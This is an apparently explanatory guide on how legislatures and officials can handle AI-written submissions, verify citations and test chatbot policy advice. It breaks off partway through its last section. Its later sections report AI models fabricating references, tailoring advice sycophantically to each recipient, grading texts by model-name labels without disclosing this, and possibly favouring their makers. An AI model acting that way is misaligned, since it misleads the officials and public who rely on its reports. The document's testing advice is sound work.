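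This shows a reader where to look harder, for instance at the table, which a ticked box would not. But it omits the model's name and version, the prompts and the number of runs, so nobody could repeat any of the work. The submitter also decides which changes affect only the language and which affect the substance, and has a motive to put too many in the first group. Even an honest submitter can misjudge a change. If she asks a chatbot to tighten "the grant may have raised employment in some counties" and it returns "the grant raised employment", she may see a style edit, although the claim has changed.

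A committee could combine the two approaches. Everyone would declare whether a model wrote or rewrote any of the text, and those who said yes would add a sentence or two on what it contributed. The committee would ask for a full provenance record only where it meant to rely on a claim or recommendation that came from the model. A pensioner who used a chatbot to fix her spelling wouldn't have to provide one, and most of the work would fall on the few submissions that might end up in the committee's report.

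### Why detection software cannot replace disclosure

All of these rules depend on people telling the truth. Software can look for AI text without their help, but it can also flag many people who wrote their own submissions. Suppose that a committee receives 1,000 submissions, 100 of them written by AI, and uses a detector that catches 90 per cent of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The detector flags 90 AI-written submissions and 45 of the 900 human-written ones, so people wrote one third of the 135 submissions it flags. It also misses ten AI-written submissions.

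The 5 per cent error rate sounds much better than one wrong flag in three because it applies to a far larger group. If *p* is the share of submissions that AI wrote, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, the proportion of flags that are wrong is

*f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*).

If only 20 of the 1,000 submissions were AI-written, the same detector would flag 18 of them and 49 human ones, so 73 per cent of its flags would be wrong. If 500 were AI-written, about 5 per cent of its flags would be wrong. A committee does not know *p* in advance, so it cannot tell how far to trust a flag even if the seller has stated *d* and *f* correctly.

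The rates in this example are assumptions. Real rates vary with the detector, the model and how much a person has edited the text. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because of its limited accuracy, as the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted at the time. Detectors may have improved since then, but so have the models whose text they are meant to detect.

Even a perfect detector could not replace a provenance record. It could show that a model wrote a paragraph, but not which prompt the submitter used, how many answers they discarded or whether they checked the result. It would also flag someone who worked out their own argument and asked a chatbot to improve the English, a use that South Oxfordshire lists among the benefits.

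Some traces of chatbot use are more reliable than a detector's estimate based on style. ChatGPT adds a tag to web addresses in its output. AGI reports that Guardian Australia found such tags in the references of more than 100 submissions to the current Australian parliament, and found at least 39 submissions with apparently fabricated citations. A tag is good evidence that a link came from ChatGPT, but the submitter may have used the chatbot only to search for sources, and anyone who knows about the tag can delete it. Like a detector's flag, a tag gives a clerk reason to ask the submitter about it, but rejecting a submission on that basis alone would be unfair.

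### Mass comments under false names

When thousands of people write to a regulator or a legislator, officials often want to know how many hold each view, so whether the senders are real matters more than which model they used. A constituent who asks a chatbot for a letter, reads it and agrees with it has expressed her opinion, but a letter in the name of someone who never saw it is false evidence of opinion, even if a person wrote all of it.

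The best-known case dates from 2017, before chatbots, when the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The Brennan Center reports that bots sent more than a million comments from fake constituents supporting repeal, and that regulators discovered this only because hundreds of thousands of the comments were so similar. A language model removes that clue because it can word every comment differently at almost no cost.

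Readers may not notice whether a person or an AI system wrote a message. In 2020 researchers sent about 35,000 emails on policy issues to more than 7,000 American state legislators. People had written half of them, and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had written the rest. The researchers compared reply rates, assuming that legislators would not answer emails they thought a machine had written. On three issues the reply rates showed no statistically detectable difference. On the other three the AI-written emails got fewer replies, but only by 2 per cent on average. Reply rates are an indirect measure, because an office may send a standard reply to an email that its staff find suspicious. Still, GPT-3's writing was weak by current standards, so legislators would probably find it harder to spot AI-written emails today.

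Even a small inquiry can have trouble with AI-written material, as two recent Australian cases show. In July 2025 the Senate set up a committee on misinformation about climate change and energy. The terms of reference in the Australian Senate (2026) report include astroturfing (faking grassroots support) and the use of bots and generative AI. The committee published 243 submissions, few enough for staff to read, and some of them contained fake content generated by AI, according to *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* (Downie, 2026). In the other case, a joint committee's submission had to come down from the parliament's website because it contained false information about a third party that AI had invented. iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'* reports that Senator Richard Colbeck described the case to colleagues and asked whether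 secretariats have the capacity to check.

Simple identity checks prove little about who sent a comment. Regulations.gov, the website where most US federal agencies collect comments, uses reCAPTCHA, a test that looks for signs of automated behaviour. It can slow down a bot, but a person could pass it and paste in text under somebody else's name. The Brennan Center cites research that found reCAPTCHA still hinders people with visual impairments. It also collects data about users. The Australian House asks people who submit online to open an account with a name and a valid email address, but an email address is easy to get.

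Requiring an identity document would stop more impostors, but it would exclude people who have no suitable document and could frighten off employees who want to report on their employer. The Australian House already lets people ask it to publish their submission without their name. A committee could keep that option by verifying identities in private, but it would then hold a file of names that someone might leak. The Brennan Center recommends collecting as little data as possible, deleting it regularly and offering other routes for people with disabilities or poor internet access. It also suggests more public hearings and surveys of people an agency already knows are real, since bots cannot easily distort either.

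A less intrusive check is to contact a random sample of the listed senders and ask whether they wrote the submissions in their names. If 30 per cent of the names on a large docket were borrowed without permission, a sample of 20 would almost certainly include at least one (1 − 0.7²⁰ is over 99.9 per cent), and a sample of 100 would estimate the share to within about nine percentage points. Those figures assume that everyone replies. Invented people won't, and neither will many real ones, so officials would have to follow up by post or telephone before drawing any conclusion from a missing reply.

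## Checking facts and citations

Even a full provenance record does not show whether a claim is true. Suppose a cycling charity sends a city council a submission, drafted with a chatbot, in favour of congestion pricing, which charges drivers to enter a busy area. The submission cites a journal article for its main claim, that congestion pricing cuts peak traffic by 15–25 per cent. A clerk could check the submission in six steps.

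1. List the factual claims one by one.
2. Rank them by whether the decision would change if they were false.
3. Confirm that each cited source exists.
4. Confirm that the source supports the claim.
5. Judge the source's quality and date.
6. Look for confirmation that does not trace back to the same source.

This proposal is based on ordinary fact-checking, and some governments already ask their staff to do parts of it. The Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs* tells staff to check names, dates, numbers, references to laws, quotations and citations against original documents, official websites or peer-reviewed work. It does not ask them to rank the claims, so someone with only an hour could spend it on the less important ones.

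### Choosing which claims to check

The charity's sentence about congestion pricing contains five claims: that traffic fell, that it fell by 15–25 per cent, that it fell at peak times, that the charge caused the fall, and that the same would happen in another city. The clerk should list these separately because evidence for one may not support the others. A traffic count can show a fall, for example, but a recession or a new metro line could have caused it. The list should also include claims that have no reference.

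To rank the claims, the clerk asks what the council would do if each one were false. Suppose the city's engineers have calculated that the scheme will pay for itself only if traffic falls by at least 15 per cent. The decision would stand if the true fall were 18 per cent instead of 22, but 11 per cent would reverse it, so the bottom of the range needs the most careful check. If the submission gave the wrong year for the start of Stockholm's scheme, the council could ignore the error.

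The most striking number in a submission is not always the most important thing to check. In *Protecting the Next Generation*, the Australian non-profit OurFutures Institute asks the federal government for A$20 million over four years to teach young people about gambling. It says average yearly gambling losses rise from $30 a person at ages 16–17 to $812 at ages 18–19. The case for acting would be nearly as strong if the second figure were $600, but the money would be wasted if the lessons did not reduce gambling. As evidence that the lessons would work, the institute cites a trial of more than 5,000 students, in which those who took its vaping course were 65 per cent less likely to vape a year later. Even if that result is exactly right, it is about vaping. A clerk should therefore list "lessons like these reduce gambling" as a separate claim and ask for evidence about gambling.

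### Whether the source exists

A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist, or credits a work to someone who did not write it. A clerk can usually catch one within minutes by searching for the exact title, looking at the journal issue's table of contents and checking the named author's list of publications. Most recent papers have a DOI, a permanent code that should lead to the paper even if its publisher moves it. All the details have to match, because a language model can combine a real researcher and a real journal with an invented title.

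Faulty references appeared in a report that the Australian communications minister, Anika Wells, published in 2025 in support of the ban on social media for children under 16. The report described an A$3.48 million trial of age-verification technology by a British organisation, the Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS). According to Týden.cz's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026), a Guardian analysis found errors in six citations. Some DOIs led to no paper and others to the wrong one. An ACCS spokesman first denied any use of AI, then said staff had used it to reword and shorten some paragraphs, but not to produce citations.

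According to Biometric Update's *Australian age assurance regulator a step closer to stronger investigatory powers*, the Guardian also found four citations that identified ChatGPT as their source. Tony Allen, who runs ACCS, told the outlet that only three citations were in question. One had a wrong DOI, one named the wrong author, and one was missing part of its link. People make these mistakes without AI, but Allen's explanation covers only three citations, and the Guardian counted six. It also doesn't explain why the references name ChatGPT if nobody used it to find sources.

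The government called the errors a "handful" in 26 pages of citations. In a dissenting committee report, Senator Fatima Payman asked ACCS for an apology and a refund. She rejected its claim that the links had worked when it delivered its own report. A clerk could check ordinary web links by looking for archived copies from the month of delivery, although a missing copy would not prove that the page never existed.

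How much these errors matter depends on what the government used the report for. Most of the report describes ACCS's own tests of existing products, and a chapter on newer technologies cites the academic papers. Correcting the six citations probably wouldn't change the test results, but anyone who relies on that chapter now has good reason to check all its references.

In 2026, four journalists at Guardian Australia looked for the same problem in every submission to the current parliament. AGI reports that their program extracted the references and compared them with several online academic databases. A missing match does not prove that a reference is fake, because a genuine council report or an old book may not be in any academic database. The journalists therefore checked the submissions with a high share of unmatched references by hand, and found at least 39 with apparently fabricated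 citations. Some of these had only a few false references, while in others none of the cited works existed. They came from people and organisations across the political spectrum. Many submitters had not known that AI could make this kind of mistake, and others knew but had not noticed it in their own text.

The real number is probably higher than 39, because the method cannot find AI-written submissions that have no references, and a submission with two invented papers among fifty real ones might never have reached the manual check. Since 39 is a count and not a rate, it does not show how common the problem is among all submissions.

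Some of the false material ended up in committees' own reports, where it is harder to catch because readers may reasonably assume that somebody checked the studies cited. The chair of the committee that held the inquiry into family violence and suicide said that committees should accept evidence for what it is but also question it during the inquiry. An open inquiry probably can't check every submission before publishing it, but it can check the far fewer references it repeats in its report. A government can also check the references in a policy before issuing it. Scroll.in reports that South Africa's government had to withdraw a draft AI policy after false citations got into it.

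Search engines have become less useful for this step. A search for an invented title used to return no matches, which exposed it as fake. Google's AI summary now sometimes describes the invented work as if it were real, according to AGI. In some cases, both the summary and ChatGPT cited the submission that contained the false reference. A clerk should therefore count a source as real only after finding the work itself, or its entry in a library catalogue or on the publisher's site.

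### Whether the source supports the claim

A citation can point to a real source that does not support the claim. The OurFutures Institute circulated a separate evidence review to support its request for A$20 million. According to SBC News (2026), the review claimed that a government inquiry had found a return of $8–10 on every dollar spent on prevention in schools. The inquiry was real, but the figure does not appear in it. Avvenire's *L'AI sta distruggendo la ricerca?* (2026) attributes the inquiry to the Productivity Commission, an economic advisory body to the Australian government, and adds that its report was sceptical about gambling projects in schools.

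A clerk who confirmed only that the inquiry existed would have accepted the claim. Searching the report for the figure would have shown within minutes that it was missing. But the clerk would have had to read what the commission wrote about schools to learn that it doubted the whole approach, and a A$20 million decision justified spending an afternoon on that reading.

Guardian Australia found at least 21 problematic references in the review. Two were papers credited to Samantha Thomas, a professor of public health at Deakin University, who never wrote them. The institute's chief executive, Ken Wallace, apologised, blamed an "editing tool" for reordering the references, and promised to verify them line by line. Reordering could leave a claim next to the wrong source, but it would not create the two papers credited to Thomas unless the tool also rewrote the entries.

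An invented paper can also misrepresent real research. The nonexistent paper that Drilldown Reports cited was attributed to Divna Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and misstated her team's findings. She called it disturbing because it looked real enough to convince someone who only glanced at it. Drilldown told Guardian Australia that it noticed the errors only after the deadline for corrections. A committee that accepts corrections to references until it reports would lose very little and might avoid repeating a false reference.

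Quotations need the same check, even when they are attributed to a court. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how Deloitte's report on welfare for the Australian government contained an invented quotation from a federal judgment. A clerk can search the judgment for the quoted words, then read the surrounding paragraph to see whether the judge was stating a conclusion or describing one side's argument.

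In the congestion-pricing example, the clerk might find that the journal article is real but that its 15–25 per cent refers to delays, not traffic. Delays can fall much more than traffic, because removing a few vehicles from a crowded road lets the rest move faster. In the first year of London's charge, Transport for London reported that traffic entering the area had fallen by 18 per cent and congestion, which it measured as delay, by about 30 per cent. A chatbot that confused the two would badly misstate the charge's effect in London, even though the report it cited was real.

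### What three cities measured

The best sources for the traffic claim are the original counts published by the City of Stockholm, Transport for London and New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority.

| City and period | What the figure counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, trial from January to July 2006 | Vehicles crossing the boundary of the charging area during charging hours | −22% |
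| London, first year from February 2003 | Vehicles with four or more wheels entering the area during charging hours | −18% |
| New York, first year from January 2025 | Vehicles entering the area, compared with the number expected without the charge | −11% |

Two of the three results are within the charity's range, but none is a figure for peak traffic. Stockholm and London charged drivers from early morning until about half past six in the evening, so their figures include the middle of the day. A more accurate claim would be that charges in three cities cut the number of vehicles entering by about 11 to 22 per cent in their first months or year. This matters to a council that needs a cut of at least 15 per cent, because the submission implied that the scheme would certainly pay for itself, and on the corrected figures it might not. The council would have to work out whether its roads, fares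 and proposed charge are more like Stockholm's or New York's.

Stockholm provides the best evidence that the charge caused traffic to fall. The city stopped charging at the end of July 2006, and most of the traffic came back. When the charge returned in August 2007, traffic fell again. A recession or a new metro line is very unlikely to have produced changes at those same times.

London shows why the date matters. By 2008 Transport for London was reporting that delays in the original charging area were back to about their level before the charge, although the number of vehicles entering was still lower. It attributed the increase in delays mainly to roadworks and changes that had reduced the space for cars. The first year's 30 per cent is accurate, but on its own it is weak evidence of lasting relief from congestion.

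The London and New York figures also come from the bodies that collect the charge. These bodies have the best data but also an interest in showing success, so independent confirmation is worth seeking. Suppose the clerk finds Stockholm's 22 per cent in a newspaper, a think tank's briefing and a second chatbot's answer. If all three took it from the city's evaluation, the clerk still has only one source. To find this out, the clerk would have to trace each reference back to whoever counted the vehicles. For New York, economists who analysed Google Maps data in 2025 found that traffic in the charging area had sped up. Their data did not come from the toll system, so they are independent evidence that the charge had an effect, though they do not confirm the 11 per cent.

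### How many references to check

Checking only the first few references is a bad way to save time, even though a long submission may have hundreds. In 2025, lawyers for a teenager charged with murder in the Australian state of Victoria found that the first citations in an AI-assisted submission were accurate and assumed that the rest were too, according to CBS News' *Lawyer apologizes for fake quotes, fabricated judgments generated by AI*. The prosecutor received the submission and didn't check it either. The judge's staff discovered the problem when they couldn't find some of the cases and asked for copies.

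Choosing references at random works better, and the clerk can calculate how well. If a share *f* of the references is false, each random check has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a genuine one. The probability that *n* checks find at least one false reference is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 5 per cent of the references are false, 30 checks have a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one, and 59 checks have a 95 per cent chance. Reaching 95 per cent takes 14 checks if 20 per cent are false, and about 300 if only 1 per cent are. These figures assume a long list and understate the chance for a short one. If two references in a list of 40 are false, for instance, 30 checks have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one.

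If a check of 30 items from a long list finds no errors, the clerk can be fairly confident that fewer than 10 per cent of the items on the list are false, but not that none are. Even if nearly 10 per cent were false, a sample of 30 would contain no errors about one time in twenty.

False references may also cluster in one part of a document, where an author relied on a chatbot for an unfamiliar subject. Suppose the 26 pages of citations in the age-verification report hold 390 references, six of them faulty. Thirty random checks across the whole list would have only about a 38 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty reference. If all six were in a chapter with 40 references, ten random checks in that chapter would have about an 85 per cent chance. It is better to sample each chapter separately and, if a check finds an invented paper, to check the rest of that chapter's references.

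Sampling the reference list misses two kinds of error. If the clerk confirms only that each source exists, a real source that the author has misdescribed will pass, as the Productivity Commission's report would have. A false claim with no source won't be in the reference list. The OurFutures request asserts, without a reference, that intervention costs more and works less well once gambling habits have formed. This may well be true, but checking every reference in the request would not show whether it is. When Australian academics used Google Bard for a Senate submission, the errors Information Age describes were false allegations about consulting firms, which a clerk looking only for nonexistent papers could have missed.

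The remedy is to sample claims instead of references and to read the source for each one. At two minutes each, confirming that 59 papers exist would take about two hours. At 20 minutes each, finding and reading the relevant passages for 59 claims would take about 20 hours. A committee with limited staff could check every claim that would change its decision, then a random sample of the others. True claims can still mislead through framing, which needs a separate check.

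### What software can do

Parliaments would like software to do some of this work. An iTnews report on the submission that a joint committee had to withdraw mentioned hopes of finding a fact-checking tool. Checking whether a reference exists is the easiest part to automate. Guardian Australia's program shows that this is feasible for a whole parliament's submissions, provided people check the references the program cannot match.

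Judging whether a source supports a claim is harder, because the software has to interpret both. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to split medical answers into single statements and decide whether the cited pages supported each one. The language model's decisions agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors 88 per cent of the time. The researchers then used this method to test seven models on 800 medical questions. Even for OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) with web search, about 30 per cent of the statements were not supported by the cited sources.

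A committee could use a checker of that quality to decide what to read first. Suppose a submission has 200 cited claims, ten of them unsupported, and the checker correctly judges 88 per cent of both the supported and the unsupported claims. It would flag about nine of the ten unsupported claims and wrongly flag about 23 of the other 190. Most of its flags would be mistaken, but a clerk can settle each one by opening the source, and there is no such way to settle a detector's flag that a text is AI-written. The clerk would read about 32 sources instead of 200. Since the checker would also miss about one of the ten unsupported claims, the clerk should still read the sources for the claims that matter most, flagged or not.

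Deciding whether a claim is true is harder still when no source is given. AVeriTeC, a research competition in automated fact-checking, tests systems on real claims that professional fact-checkers have already examined. A system has to find evidence in a prepared collection of documents and give a verdict, and it gets credit only if the verdict is right and the evidence is adequate. The winner in 2025 scored 33 per cent. The organisers had limited entrants to freely available models that could run on one graphics processor and answer within a minute, so the result is a better guide to checkers that need little computing power than to the best ones.

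Researchers have also measured the accuracy of citations in "deep research" reports, for which an AI system searches the web for several minutes and then writes a long answer with references. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2025) found that between 40 and 80 per cent of citations were accurate, depending on the system. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du and colleagues, 2025) found that between 78 and 90 per cent were accurate for four commercial products. The gap is not surprising, because the two teams asked different questions and scored the answers differently, and both relied on language models for much of the judging. Even at 90 per cent, a report with 60 citations would have about six that do not support the text.

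These studies tested systems that companies have since updated or replaced, and current ones may well do better. A committee that wants to use a checker could test it on 100 claims from past inquiries whose sources staff have already read, including some they know are unsupported. Staff could then count how many supported claims the checker rejects and how many unsupported claims it accepts. They should avoid using the model that drafted a submission to check it, because a model that has learned a false figure may also accept that figure when checking.

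## Checking recommendations for framing, flattery and missing options

Correcting every figure in the cycling charity's submission doesn't tell a clerk whether the council should charge drivers. In June 2026, Helming and Marsh wrote guidelines called *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* for the campaigning and research organisation AlgorithmWatch. They give two answers that a chatbot might return to the question "What's the best approach to reducing urban traffic congestion?" One recommends congestion pricing as the most efficient solution, because it cuts peak traffic, raises money for public transport and has the support of economists. The other recommends more public transport, because it addresses the root cause, serves all income levels equally and reduces emissions. Helming and Marsh regard both answers as factually defensible, but a minister who saw only one could easily choose a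 different policy depending on which it was.

### The four parts of a recommendation

A recommendation depends on a goal, a selection of options, predictions of their effects and the weight given to different people's interests. Any of these can mislead even when every stated fact is true.

The question about traffic included no criterion for the "best" approach. "Best" meant efficient in the pricing answer and fair in the transit answer, and neither answer included a note that this was a choice. In the guidelines' worked case, an invented minister wants less peak-hour congestion in city centres within five years. A new metro line might be an excellent investment but open too late to meet that goal.

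Each answer also recommends a single option, and neither mentions parking charges, bus lanes or night-time deliveries.

The predicted effects can be accurate but incomplete. The pricing answer gives the fall in peak traffic but not the effect on roads just outside the charging area, or on people who stop making a trip because they can't afford it. The transit answer leaves out the cost and the years of construction. The choice of period also matters. Delays in London fell in the first year of charging, but that improvement had gone by 2008.

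The weights are usually the hardest part to see. Suppose a city has 60,000 better-off commuters and 40,000 on low incomes. A charge would save each better-off commuter time worth £300 a year and cost each low-income commuter £100. Better buses would be worth £100 a year to each better-off commuter and £150 to each low-income commuter. If a pound counts the same for everyone, the charge is better, with a total benefit of £14 million against £12 million. If a pound to a low-income commuter counts *w* times as much, the totals in millions are 18 − 4*w* for the charge and 6 + 6*w* for the buses, so the buses are better whenever *w* is above 1.2. A chatbot that adds up the pounds and recommends the charge has set *w* at 1 without asking the council, even though its arithmetic is correct.

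Helming and Marsh use a similar breakdown to decide which uses of a chatbot need checking. Officials should check a use if it could affect the goal, whose interests count most, the account of causes and effects, the options or the justification. Copying data from documents into a table usually affects none of these, so it needs only a check for accuracy.

### Writing down the goal and options first

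The simplest protection is to decide what you want before asking. In the guidelines' worked example, an official called Alex first lists the people affected by congestion, their interests and the likely trade-offs, using only material the department already has. Alex sends the list to a manager, Morgan, before opening the chatbot. Later additions are labelled, so Morgan can see which ideas were added after Alex opened the chatbot and ask who came up with them.

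The order matters because people find it hard to reconstruct afterwards what they would have thought on their own. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (April 2026). He dictates unstructured ideas, asks the chatbot to organise them and add two or three more, thinks about the result and starts again, usually four or five times. He begins with his own ideas, but after five rounds he might struggle to say which ones were his. Outsiders can't find out either, because his ministry said in response to a freedom-of-information request that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

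An official's list has gaps too. A department that has always planned for drivers may forget people who can't drive, so Alex also asks the chatbot which groups the list has missed. Morgan still concludes that the chatbot had too much influence on the shortlist, and plans to open a meeting with outside experts by asking for their proposals before showing them the department's. That seems wise, because experts who see a shortlist first will probably spend the meeting discussing it. Helming and Marsh offer this as advice and do not report a trial of it. But a list takes perhaps half an hour to write, so even a small benefit would make it worthwhile.

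### Changing one detail at a time

The guidelines also describe tests for three risks. In each test, the user changes something that shouldn't affect the answer and checks whether the answer changes.

| Risk | What the user changes | What the user compares | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: the model fits its answer to what the user seems to want | The audience or concern mentioned in the prompt | The recommendation and its trade-offs | The advice follows the audience |
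| Bias against sources | The name attached to an identical argument, including no name at all | The model's assessment of the argument | The assessment follows the name |
| False consensus among colleagues who used chatbots | The wording of the prompts, and settings such as temperature | Everyone's prompts and answers | The answers agree because the prompts share an assumption |

The swap test for sycophancy only works if the swapped detail shouldn't affect the answer. When Alex asks how to reduce congestion while limiting costs for low-income commuters, the chatbot switches from recommending pricing to recommending public transport. Alex has changed the goal, so the switch isn't a sign of flattery. The same switch would be a sign of flattery if Alex had asked the original question twice, once for a minister known to like road charges and once for one known to dislike them.

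One pair of answers is not enough, because a model's answers also vary by chance. If a model recommends pricing on 70 per cent of runs whoever the audience is, two runs will differ 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Ten runs for each audience make it much easier to tell a real difference from chance. If nine of the ten answers for one minister recommend pricing and only two for the other do, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred such comparisons.

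In the source test, the user gives the model the same argument under different names and then with no name. Helming and Marsh suggest also asking what evidence someone would need to accept the claim, which moves attention from the author to the argument. The strength of an argument that states all its premises shouldn't depend on who wrote it. But the name is sometimes relevant. If a submission reports traffic counts that nobody else can see, it matters whether a university or a toll company did the counting.

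False consensus arises when several officials consult a chatbot separately and get the same advice. Suppose three colleagues all recommend congestion pricing, and their prompts all came from a template asking for the most "cost-effective" measure. They should remove "cost-effective" and ask again. If the answers now differ, the template produced the agreement. If the answers still match, that may only be the model's usual answer, so the colleagues should count all three as one opinion.

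Comparing one chatbot's recommendation with another's does not always reveal its flaws. When the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out the formula behind them and noticed that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to "solve" trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch acknowledges that nobody can prove officials got it from a chatbot, and the formula is simple enough that a person could have devised it. But an official who compared those chatbots' answers would have found reassuring agreement on a method that the chatbots described as extremely simplistic.

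### What such tests have found

AlgorithmWatch ran swap tests of this kind on prompts that officials might write. In one, a policy analyst asks a model to answer two emails before a hearing on AI regulation in the German parliament. The first, from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD, supports strong regulation. In the second, the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU worries that regulation will burden smaller firms. Both offices ask what the evidence most strongly supports and request an answer that acknowledges uncertainty. The model wrote to Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and to Merz's office that it favoured caution, each time with medium confidence.

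Someone who reads both replies will see the contradiction, but each office would receive only its own. The test does not show what caused the reversal, because the emails differ in the sender's stated opinion as well as in party, and the prompt included an instruction to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. AlgorithmWatch describes its tests as small-scale and says that similar changes sometimes had no such effect, so the tests show that such a reversal can happen, but not how often.

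For the source test, AlgorithmWatch asked for a rating from 0 to 1 of an argument that climate policy should include nuclear power. The argument scored 0.78 when attributed to the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, a university research body, and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation. The model's explanation was that the foundation has long opposed nuclear power, which made the attribution implausible. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously when it comes from someone who used to reject it. The model's doubt is partly reasonable, since a surprising attribution may be wrong, but the task was to rate the strength of the argument, which a false attribution would not weaken. An official who used such ratings to sort submissions could miss those in which an organisation had changed its position, which are often among the most informative.

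In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to grade texts in a spreadsheet. A single language model had written all the texts, but the researchers labelled them as the work of different models. Every agent they tested gave higher marks to texts labelled with the name of a more capable model. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. The agents' reports mostly gave no sign that the labels had affected the marks. Removing the names before asking a model to compare submissions is therefore safer than asking it to ignore them.

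Betley and colleagues also found that models can favour the user in plain estimates. They asked models for quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user had a bet with a friend about the answer. In one version, which side of a threshold the number fell on decided whether the user or the friend chose a charity. Anthropic's Claude models tended to give numbers that let the user choose. Officials also ask for rough estimates that are hard to check, often after mentioning which result would be convenient.

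### How models perform on real policy material

Swap tests show whether advice is stable, but stable advice can still be bad. Two studies have compared models' output with documents that public bodies produced.

In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models 15 Romanian law proposals and asked for the most likely official justification of each. Each model answered five times per proposal, for a total of 450 answers. A language model then scored how close each answer came to the real memorandum, from 1 to 5. The three models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 4.6, and the three from Meta averaged between 3.75 and 4.0.

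The models did best on procedural changes and on laws that carry out European Union directives, with an average of 4.53. The lowest average was 3.93, for a proposal to reserve money for one religious institution. For politically unusual proposals like that one, the models gave plausible reasons from general templates instead of the real ones. The difference between the two averages is fairly small, but the judge never gave a score below 3, so it used only half of its scale. It also tended to score longer answers higher, which may have helped the OpenAI and Anthropic models because they wrote about twice as much.

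Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a law was a good idea. A memorandum of this kind is the sponsors' case for their proposal, so a model that reproduces it also reproduces their goal, their options and the weight they gave each consideration. This is useful to a legislator who wants to know what the sponsors will argue, but one who wants independent advice has reason for caution, because the model was most convincing when it repeated the official framing.

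In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models write recommendations from a report's findings. They collected 493 recommendations, and the findings behind them, from 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and child protection. They gave the findings to the models and asked for new recommendations. Specialists with policy experience then rated 240 of those by OpenAI's GPT-4o. On a scale from 1 to 3, the recommendations scored about 2.8 for relevance to the findings and about 2.5 for agreement with the human-written version. The specialists judged around 60 per cent of them actionable, meaning that an agency could put them into practice.

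Models newer than GPT-4o may do better. It is also hard to say whether 60 per cent is low without a similar rating of the human recommendations, some of which look weak. One case review found that staff should have explored a family's key relationships, but the human recommendation was a seven-minute briefing on gut feelings and professional curiosity. A model that disagreed with that recommendation might well deserve a higher mark.

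The ratings covered fluency, coherence, relevance and practicality, but not whether a better option existed, what the recommendation would cost or who would lose from it. Agreement among the specialists was also fairly low, and two of the three models tested as automatic graders gave higher scores to their own output. A committee that asks a chatbot to judge the chatbot's own recommendation should expect the same problem.

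### Why a persuasive answer may be wrong

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reasons not to treat the persuasiveness of a chatbot's recommendation as a sign that it is sound. In four experiments with 6,923 people, the researchers compared AI systems with human persuaders who had incentives to try hard, including cash prizes of up to £1,000. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again.

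Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about another topic. AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment with real money, an AI system raised more for the charity Save the Children than professional canvassers from a firm that had been fundraising for the charity for seven years.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to human speed and message length, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. Participants could also barely detect falsehoods.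 The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had a correlation of 0.05 with their feeling that the other side had lied or made things up.

If false cases persuade about as often as true ones, readers who are persuaded by a case have learned almost nothing about whether it is true. The AI systems' advantage over humans fell only from 7.0 points among less informed participants to 5.4 among better informed ones, so officials may still be susceptible even if they know more than participants in an online study. The systems were instructed to persuade, and an official who reads a lobbyist's AI-written brief is in much the same position as the participants. Even the neutral advice an official might ask for usually contains many claims. The effect fades from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but a committee may vote within the same week.

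Asking for shorter answers would limit the number of claims, though AlgorithmWatch notes research suggesting that requests to be concise can make chatbots less accurate. It is probably better to ask for the few claims on which the recommendation depends, check those, and ask the model to argue for the opposite policy at the same length. If both cases are convincing, their persuasiveness doesn't show which policy is better.

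### When the model's maker has a stake

A committee drafting rules for AI companies may well use those companies' products to do it. It has reason to be cautious, as it would about letting an oil company's employee write its briefing on fuel duty, because the models might favour their makers.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested this with 21 models from seven companies. They collected 206 negative news stories about the companies and asked the models to discuss them, using 25 kinds of prompt. Other models scored how favourable each answer was, without being told who had written it. Because a model may be lenient towards every company, and some scandals are milder than others, Finke and Casper adjusted for each model's general tone and for how all the models treated each story. They then looked for any extra leniency towards the model's own maker.

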